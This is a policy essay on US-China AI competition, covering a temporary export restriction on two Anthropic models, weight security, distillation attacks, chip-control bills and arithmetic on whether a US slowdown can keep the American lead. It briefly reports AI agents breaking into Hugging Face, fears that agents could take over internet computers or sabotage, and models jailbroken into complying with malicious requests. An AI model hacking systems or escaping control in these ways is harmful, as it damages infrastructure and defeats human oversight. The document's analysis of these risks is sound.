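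Some security experts think that holding models back does more harm than good. Willison sees the Hugging Face incident as evidence that unequal access to the best models makes software harder to protect. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, similarly called for broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. OpenAI also argued after the incident that models with strong hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By this argument, the letter of 12 June did some damage because it took Fable and Mythos away from defenders along with everyone else. Whether giving selected partners an early start is enough depends on who is selected. They may well include a large bank, but probably not the volunteer who maintains a small program that the bank relies on.

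### Caution or selective power?

When two companies sell models that can do equal damage, the government is responding to the danger if it holds back both. If it holds back only one, either officials don't know about the other or they have another motive.

Lutnick's letter named only one company, Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws is self-interested, but it has some support because OpenAI's model scored not far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. The letter also came three months after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in a separate dispute, so a suspicious reader could see it as a continuation of that dispute.

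But there is decent evidence against that reading. Anthropic's model scored highest in the ExploitGym results, so it was reasonable to start with it. The government asked another developer for restraint only two weeks later. Commerce also lifted its restriction in less than three weeks while the Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force, which would be strange if the purpose was to punish the company.

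The concern was probably genuine, but the process was arbitrary. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets out a fair procedure based on technical facts. Without one, the government can take a product off the market because of a single tip. Companies may then report their competitors' weaknesses and keep quiet about their own, which would harm a testing system that depends on their cooperation.

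Using export law also affected who lost access, because that law treats people differently by nationality. The letter shut out the British government's AI testers, who had helped check Fable's safeguards before launch, but an American criminal could still use Fable. Under a law about dangerous products, the decision would have depended on whether the safeguards worked.

Officials wanted to delay an enemy's access to the abilities of the most advanced models, and sometimes the public's, while speeding up the government's own access. Three days after the June order, Trump signed the memorandum that called for a faster Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons. It also told agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Those models were supposed to be reliable and controllable, but the aim was to get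 them into use quickly.

Cyber danger has still had more effect on policy than the arguments about weapons, DNA or interpretability. It appears in policy texts and voluntary promises, though it has little dedicated money. For 18 days a binding rule also backed it. It is the only one of these arguments with a documented case of the fifth step, because the letter shows that the government restricted the models on security grounds. No comparable rule on releases is in force now. The restriction applied to the use of two finished models, so Anthropic could continue training the next one, although its foreign employees could not work with either finished model for two weeks.

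## Which kinds of caution do China hawks support?

The restriction on Fable and Mythos was temporary, but China hawks want permanent limits on what Chinese companies and spies can get from the American AI industry, including trained models, the models' answers and the chips that run them. They want to protect the American lead, so they support cautious steps that keep China from narrowing it. Some of those steps would also make AI safer.

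### Why security comes before speed

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in June 2026 that "China will buy what it can and steal the rest" (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026).

American companies spend years and billions of dollars building a lead, but it lasts only as long as China has to do the same work itself. If Chinese spies copy a model's weights, the lead from that model disappears the same day. If a Chinese company trains its own model on the American model's answers, or rents American chips it isn't allowed to buy, the lead shrinks more slowly. Building the next model faster doesn't help much, because China can get that one in the same ways. So a hawk should want a company to secure a model before releasing it, even if that delays the release.

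How long a company should pause to secure its model depends on the size of its lead. Suppose its best model is nine months ahead of anything in China, and it could make the weights impossible to steal by stopping other work for a month. China would catch up by a month during the pause, leaving a lead of eight months. Without the pause, the company would keep all nine months unless a theft cut the lead to zero. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of theft is more than one in nine, or 11%. With a lead of only three months, the chance would have to be more than one in three.

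A company might decide against a pause even when the country would benefit from it. If its model is stolen, the company still has its own copy and most of its customers, but the country loses its military advantage. This gives hawks a reason to want security rules instead of relying on each company's judgment.

### Protecting the weights

In 2024 researchers at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They listed 38 ways to steal a model and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

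| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

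RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that companies would need government help to get there.

Much of the work at the higher security levels is simple in principle. A company keeps few copies of the weights, lets few people near them and limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and those machines can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy the model, which gives guards time to notice. Customers could still get answers, because text takes up little space, though a company with hundreds of millions of users would need a faster connection. The restrictions would mainly slow research, because staff who now copy a model to another machine for an experiment would have to ask permission and wait.

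Companies still seem to be well short of level 5. Mahmood wrote *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. He writes that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best models, which rules out level 5 on RAND's scale and probably level 4. He gives no evidence for individual companies, but companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. He also warns of sabotage, in which an enemy secretly trains harmful behaviour into an American model.

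No general law requires AI companies to protect their weights. The closest requirement is in Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which covers only the military's suppliers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a small, cheap model on the answers of a big, expensive one to give it some of the big one's abilities. Companies commonly and legally do this with their own models.

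A company can train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model if it can ask enough questions. American companies try to prevent this by limiting how much each customer can use a model and by refusing customers in China, so an attacker spreads its questions over many fake accounts. For example, 20,000 accounts that each ask 50 questions a day could collect 30 million answers in a month, and each account would look like a busy programmer's. The attacker never gets the model's weights, and it still needs chips to train on the answers.

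In April 2026 the government publicly accused China of doing this on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum saying the government had information about campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to work with AI companies on detecting the campaigns and to consider sanctions. China's embassy called the accusations "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, SC Media reported.

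In July, Tarun Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, put the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). He added that nearly all of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them. His estimate of the lost months is much less certain than the count of closed accounts, because Anthropic sells the models being distilled and no one can observe what Chinese companies would have achieved without the answers of American models.

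The main bill against copying American AI models is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026 with Moolenaar as a cosponsor. It would require the government to investigate foreign attempts to copy closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. The government could then impose sanctions on them or put them on the Entity List, which bars American companies from selling them controlled goods without a licence, according to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, money Congress would have to approve separately.

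The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The full House does not appear to have voted on it, and it will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't act.

Even supporters of the AI model theft bill want changes to it. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are too weak for state-backed copying, but warns that the bill could discourage legitimate research. For example, a university team that asks a model thousands of questions to look for bias could resemble an attacker. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the bill do more for cooperation with industry and that the White House address the link between distillation and chips. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks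 are illegal.

### The chip bills

In December 2025 Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China caught up (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Chips are easier to control than knowledge because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

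Under current rules, Nvidia may not sell China its most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales of an older but still powerful chip, the H200, on conditions such as adequate supply for American buyers. Chinese companies also get access to American chips in ways the government did not intend. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips that they rent in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because the export rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, cites both cases.

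Hawks have a bill for each of these problems.

| Bill | What it would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and similar countries for 18 months; require a licence for each export of lesser ones | The administration can loosen the rules by itself |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their AI chips abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment | China making its own chips |
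| Moolenaar–Gottheimer cloud bill | Make cloud companies check who is renting chips to train models | Renting |

The OVERWATCH Act has become milder. An early version would have cancelled existing export licences and given Congress 30 days to review new ones and the power to block them (Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*). The July version shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department certify to Congress that sales of lesser chips would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks, an Indiana Republican, presents his bill as writing "President Trump's policy" into law, which makes a limit on the president's discretion sound like support for him.

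Chalfant reported in late August in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) that the White House and much of the technology industry oppose the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts.

Supporters hope to pass these three as part of the annual defence bill. In July Senate leaders put them into a manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). But the Senate failed to open debate on the bill that month, so it could not adopt the package. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

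The House passed its own defence bill in July. Its Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three chip measures, and Representative Brian Mast of Florida had proposed an amendment to add chip licensing to the bill. In August, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders asking for the measures in the final version, so the House's text probably lacks them.

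The GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, passed the Senate in last year's defence bill but was dropped from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. Its failure suggests that similar bills may struggle. Banks says the administration's rule on H200s later adopted the act's main principles.

Nvidia's position has weakened this year. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*,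 2026). Huang denies that Megaspeed diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, 2026).

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes on chips and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China doesn't match the best of those models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are just a few months behind.

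The estimate of 12 to 24 months depends mostly on computing power. The paper cites an analysis of company plans which forecasts that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and use its models to help design their successors, so an advantage in chips should lead to a larger advantage in models. This is plausible, but the paper does not show how it converts a ratio of chips into a number of months. Chinese engineers could also find ways to need fewer chips, although Anthropic argues that this research requires chips too.

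Anthropic also gives a safety reason for wanting a US lead. If the United States and China are nearly tied, companies will feel pressure to skip pre-release tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The paper adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025, and CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

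But all three of the paper's recommendations are about competition: close the loopholes, stop distillation, and export American AI. None commits an American company to spending any of those 12 to 24 months on safety.

### The case for selling

Huang accepts that national security should limit what Nvidia sells, but he argues that sales to China within those limits make the United States stronger. Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips come to depend on them, while a complete ban would send those customers and their money to Huawei, which could then improve its chips and sell them around the world. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in selling to China, whose AI market Huang has valued at $50 billion.

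Alarm about China does not always lead to support for caution. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from American Global Strategies, a consultancy of former national-security officials, describes the Chinese Communist Party as a dangerous adversary that wants to control how the world uses AI. Yet it concludes that export controls on general AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". It predicts that the country that builds and sells AI fastest will win, and it recommends light regulation and a pause of five to ten years on conflicting state AI laws.

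The disagreement over selling chips to China is partly about timing. If Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, Nvidia could double China's supply from the two companies by selling it 4% of its own output. Hawks worry about what China would do with the extra computing power in the next two or three years, while Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, worries about what Huawei would become in ten.

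For the shorter period, the hawks have the better evidence. Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls, so it would probably want its own industry whatever Washington did. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". Washington licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but the Chinese government restricted them, according to an Nvidia filing in August. A government that restricts purchases of chips it needs is unlikely to let itself become dependent on them. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement.

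Huang's argument is stronger over the longer term. Export controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, and if its chips eventually become good enough, the United States will have lost both the Chinese market and its leverage. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and needs many chips itself.

### What would help even if China were not a rival

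Each of these measures also reduces other dangers if it would still be useful in a world where China had no interest in AI and the only threats were criminals, terrorists and accidents.

| Measure | Would it still be useful? |
|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Yes. A criminal with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and the same barriers can catch a disloyal employee or contain a misbehaving model |
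| Stopping distillation | Somewhat. A copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards |
| Checking who rents chips | Somewhat, if the checks covered more than the foreign groups that the current bill names |
| Tracking chips | Not much at present, though it could later help inspectors verify an international agreement |
| Banning sales of chips and chip-making equipment | Hardly at all |

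Distillation can increase the risk of misuse because Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights. If one of them copies an American model's skill at hacking and releases the result, anyone can download it, and neither government can take it back. Mahmood estimates that open-weight models take an average of three months to match the best closed ones. At that pace, a power company would have about three months to repair its software after an American laboratory first showed that a model could attack it, and slower copying would give the company more time.

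A ban on chip sales could also delay such copies by slowing Chinese laboratories in general. But it would not make an American model more reliable or a Chinese one better tested. Its main value for safety would be indirect, because a larger lead would give American companies more time to slow down if they wanted to.

### Where hawks and safety advocates part

The two groups both support chip export controls. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco welcomed the three bills on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Heritage Action supports the same three bills. Warren went further at the December hearing, calling for reining in "unlimited development" of AI. Scott said at the same hearing that losing the race was not an option.

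China hawks and people who fear losing control of AI would disagree about a company that had secured its weights perfectly. A hawk would want it to train the next model as fast as possible, because nobody could steal the result. Someone who fears losing control would be about as worried as before, because the danger they fear comes from the model itself, not theft. Mahmood is a hawk who shares some of that worry. He expects large malfunctions to become more likely as AI agents take on more important work, and he wants the government to test frontier models independently. But he rejects "doomerism" and wants to widen the US lead by deregulating AI infrastructure.

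The hawks' logic could support a stricter rule that bars companies from training any model they cannot protect from a foreign spy agency. If Mahmood is right about the state of security, that rule would stop training at every frontier company in the country. His strategy calls for securing the whole AI supply chain from theft, but it doesn't require companies to delay training until that is done.

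Negotiating with Beijing divides them as well. Many safety advocates want the two countries to agree on limits, because an American slowdown alone would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. Chhabra told senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence and wants "run-the-table dominance", which makes any agreement look like a trap. Anthropic's paper, by contrast, supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but says they will go best when the United States is far ahead. In that position, however, China may refuse to freeze its disadvantage, and the United States may see little reason to offer anything.

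Mahmood would require foreign adversaries to prove, by technical means, that they are not using AI to threaten Americans. He does not offer to have the United States prove anything in return. But if inspectors had tools to confirm from a Shanghai data centre's chips that it was not training a forbidden model, they could use the same tools in Texas. Hawks who fund such tools to police China would make a mutual agreement easier to check, even if they did not want one.

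On the yardstick, the chip controls go further than any other form of caution. They are binding rules, the fourth step, and have kept Nvidia's best chips from legal sale in China for years. Executives at Chinese laboratories blame the controls for a shortage of computing power. That is good evidence of the fifth step, though the systems delayed are Chinese. Action against distillation so far consists of a memorandum, a bill and companies' own efforts, such as Anthropic's refusal since September 2025 to serve any firm with majority Chinese ownership. Weight security, the measure most likely to slow an American laboratory, has advanced the least. No American company is publicly known to have postponed a model because it could not keep the weights safe.

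## Can a slowdown be justified as a way to keep the US lead?

A China hawk may accept a month's delay to let a company secure its model, because a theft would shorten the US lead by more than a month. Some people in the AI industry now want much longer delays, to let safety research catch up with the technology. Since September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down this much without losing the country's lead over China. Whether he is right depends mostly on what China does in the meantime.

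### Spending the lead and protecting it

A country spends its lead when it uses its extra time for safety work and lets its rival get closer. It protects its lead when it takes a cautious step because doing so keeps the rival from catching up. A slowdown can do either, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

Suppose the United States is L months ahead of China, measured in months of progress at the normal American pace, and American companies then slow down. Let r be their new pace and q China's pace, both as fractions of the normal American pace. At r = 0.5, American companies need two months to make the progress they used to make in one.

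The lead shrinks by q − r months each month, so if q is larger than r, China draws level after L/(q − r) months. Each month the United States also falls 1 − r months behind its old schedule. When China draws level, American AI is therefore L(1 − r)/(q − r) months behind where it would have been without the slowdown, and safety researchers have had that much extra time to prepare for AI that capable.

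With a lead of nine months, the results look like this:

| US pace (r) | China's pace (q) | Months until China draws level | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 0 (a full stop) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36 | 18 |
| 0 (a full stop) | 0.75 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or less | Never | No fixed limit |

If China keeps moving at the normal American pace, the United States can gain at most nine months by slowing down, however much it slows, and gaining them uses up its whole lead. If China moves at three-quarters of that pace, the United States gains more time by going at half speed than by stopping completely, because China takes longer to catch up. In the last row, the lead doesn't shrink at all, so American companies could stay at half speed for years.

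China's pace may also depend on America's. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying American models and half from its own research. If American companies slow to half speed, they produce half as much to copy, and China's pace falls from 1 to 0.75. The slowdown then gains 18 months instead of nine. A company that only copied could never get ahead of the companies it copied.

There is some evidence of such dependence. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, does well on many tests but badly on the hardest hacking tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Training on the answers of American models could explain the gap, since those models often refuse to help with hacking. But this is weak evidence about how much of China's progress comes from copying. A US slowdown would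 also take time to affect Chinese companies, because a company that is eight months behind still has eight months of existing American work to learn from.

An American slowdown could even speed China up if Beijing saw a chance to overtake the United States and spent more on AI. If China's pace rose to 1.25, slowing to half speed would gain the United States only six months.

### How far ahead is the United States?

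The most careful public estimates of the US lead come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty using a method from the study of school exams. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models and 16 sets of tasks, plotted each model's ability against its release date, and drew one trend line for the United States and one for China. The lead is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or roughly how long ago the United States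 had a model as good as China's best one now.

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times out of ten.

DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between that and the eight-month figure. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both got 96% right. On a test that CAISI had kept private, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The eight-month figure is more believable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and a developer can't train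 a model on questions it has never seen.

Two more Chinese models followed within three months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that company's June model with older American ones. Kimi K3 then beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. Chris McGuire, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put that gap at about six months.

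| Chinese model | Abilities compared | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall, on CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall, on CAISI's tests | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking | 6 months |

*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

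Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models' performance shortfall had narrowed to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. The percentages also shrink when tests become too easy, because models with similar scores on an easy test may differ greatly on a harder one.

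CAISI's eight-month estimate covers only released models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be longer or shorter than eight months.

The case for a slowdown depends as much on China's pace as on the size of the lead, and the pace is even harder to measure. CAISI found that the American frontier has tended to stay roughly eight months ahead. If the gap is steady, China has been moving at about the American pace despite the chip controls. If China were moving at three-quarters of that pace, the lead would grow by only three months a year, which would be hard to detect when the two estimates for V4 Pro alone differ by six months. Nobody can yet say with confidence which pace is right, but halving the American pace would gain twice as much time if China is moving at the slower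 one.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, objects to the idea of a single lead. He asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much, and for how long. It might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a better model also still has to find minerals, run factories and train soldiers to build and use drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other. If China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems could not detect the attacks or recover from them, China would have a serious advantage regardless of whose models ranked higher.

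This objection suggests that the nine-month example is too simple. L and q differ by ability, and on GLM-5.2's results the American lead in hacking would allow only about four months of delay. But Bauschard's point also supports caution. If a few months' lead on general tests does not decide a war, the United States can give up some of those months without much danger. People who oppose giving up any of the lead need to show which ability China would gain in that time and why the United States could not defend against it.

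### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI's capabilities without halting development. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

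He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a lot about those dangers from today's models, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with about as much access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some of this is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself.

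According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In the arithmetic above, this is the case where China keeps up the normal American pace.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for a law. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block training or releases that present an unacceptable risk.

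The most specific proposal is a waiting period during which a company with a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models. The company could still use its previous model for that work. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait as an experiment.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates how much time this would gain. He assumes generously that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, his team's median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if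 kept up throughout, would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges, but they suggest that the United States could follow the rule without losing its lead. If China did not slow down at all, the rule would shorten that lead by roughly two to five months, which is less than most estimates of its total length.

However, the waiting period as described restricts what a company does with its own model but does not stop the company from selling the model to others. A Chinese laboratory could then use fake accounts to access the model and speed up its research, while the American company that built the model had to wait. To prevent this, the company would have to delay the release too or get much better at catching fake accounts.

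### Four ways to defend a slowdown

Supporters of a slowdown can try to reconcile it with American dominance in at least four ways. Each depends on different assumptions.

| Argument | What has to be true | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Secure models before building stronger ones | Theft is likely, and the delay prevents it | Larger on average than if the company risks a theft |
| A system its owner cannot control gives no lead | Control is falling behind capability, and more time would help | Smaller on paper, but larger in models that people can use |
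| US firms slow together while export controls hold China back | All the leading US firms comply, and China slows at least as much as they do | Stays the same or grows |
| Both countries slow under a deal | China agrees, and each side can detect cheating | Stays the same |

### Secure models before building stronger ones

Even if a theft were certain to erase a nine-month lead, a pause to prevent it would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than nine months. Permanent security rules, by contrast, slow research a little every month. If they cut the American pace by a tenth while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose 1.2 months of its lead in a year. The rules would be worthwhile if they prevented such a theft and it had more than about a 13% chance of happening that year.

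This is the easiest of the four arguments for a hawk to accept, but it no longer applies once the models are secure from theft. It could have more effect under Amodei's proposed law, which would make permission to train a more capable model depend on improvements in safety and security, so a company that couldn't protect its next model would have to wait. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but expects disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

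Security also matters for the other arguments. American companies could agree to develop models at half speed, but this would not preserve their lead if Chinese spies could copy each new model as it was finished.

### A system its owner cannot control gives no lead

A model could be the best in the world at breaking into enemy networks but occasionally break into American power companies instead. No sensible commander would use it, so on this view the United States should measure its lead by the best model it can control.

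Slowing down could increase that lead. As a hypothetical example, suppose the newest American model is nine months ahead of China's, and the newest one that Americans can control is six months ahead. For simplicity, assume that China can control its weaker models.

- **If American companies keep racing for three months**, their newest model is still nine months ahead. But they have made no progress on control, so China comes within three months of the best model they can use.
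- **If they spend the three months on control instead**, their newest model is only six months ahead, but they can use it.

The second choice leaves them with twice the usable lead. This reasoning fits the goal of dominance well because it counts control as part of a model's power, much as a commander would value a tested drone over an untested one.

The premises are harder to defend. Officials have to believe that the problem is real, and incidents such as the one at Hugging Face make that easier to believe. They also have to believe that three months would be enough. If control took three years and China didn't slow down too, China would overtake both American models long before the work was finished.

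If American companies hold back a dangerous system and a Chinese laboratory builds it a year later, the accident happens in China instead and could still harm Americans. Amodei gives this risk as a reason for keeping the US lead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating AI as a weapon that people can control when he discusses China.

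The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. Amodei allows that Chinese projects could either lose control of their AI or keep it, and he expects them to dominate democracies militarily if they keep it. But his confidence in American companies is hard to reconcile with his September essay, where the most alarming example came from OpenAI and he admitted to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

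### US firms slow together while export controls hold China back

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. The commercial claim is plausible, because if every company waits 60 days, none loses customers to the others by waiting. But one large company that refused could keep the American pace close to normal, so the plan probably needs a law.

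Whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead depends on China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei calls for the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts, three bills on chips and chip-making equipment that many hawks also want.

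We can calculate how much these controls would have to achieve by again assuming that the lead is nine months and that American companies go at half speed.

| Time to be gained | China's pace must fall to |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 1 (no change) |
| 1 year | 0.88 |
| 2 years | 0.69 |
| 5 years | 0.58 |
| No fixed limit | 0.5 |

Gaining one year looks possible, since China would have to slow by only an eighth. Gaining two years, Amodei's upper figure, is much harder because China would have to slow by almost a third. The controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power for years, yet China seems to have roughly kept up with the United States. New bills would also do little about the chips Chinese companies already own.

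A longer lead would make a slowdown easier. If the United States had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, it could slow down for a year or two even if China continued at full speed. But this would mean tightening the controls first and slowing down later, whereas Amodei wants to slow down now.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) doubt that controls can do more than delay China. They accept that the controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up, but argue that scarcity also pushed companies such as DeepSeek to use chips more efficiently. China has plenty of skilled engineers, and Washington can't keep it short of computing power forever. They also warn that Beijing might respond to a threat to its survival by building an enormous data centre much faster than the United States could, or even by moving against Taiwan, where most advanced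 chips are made. Bauschard similarly argues that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out.

These warnings apply more to a country that races ahead than to one that slows down. Still, a slowdown by American companies might not reassure Beijing while the US government holds China back, because China would remain behind either way.

### Both countries slow under a deal

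If both countries move at half speed, the lead stays at nine months and neither has to stop. The argument for a deal is therefore the only one of the four that could support a slowdown of many years without relying on controls strong enough to halve China's pace.

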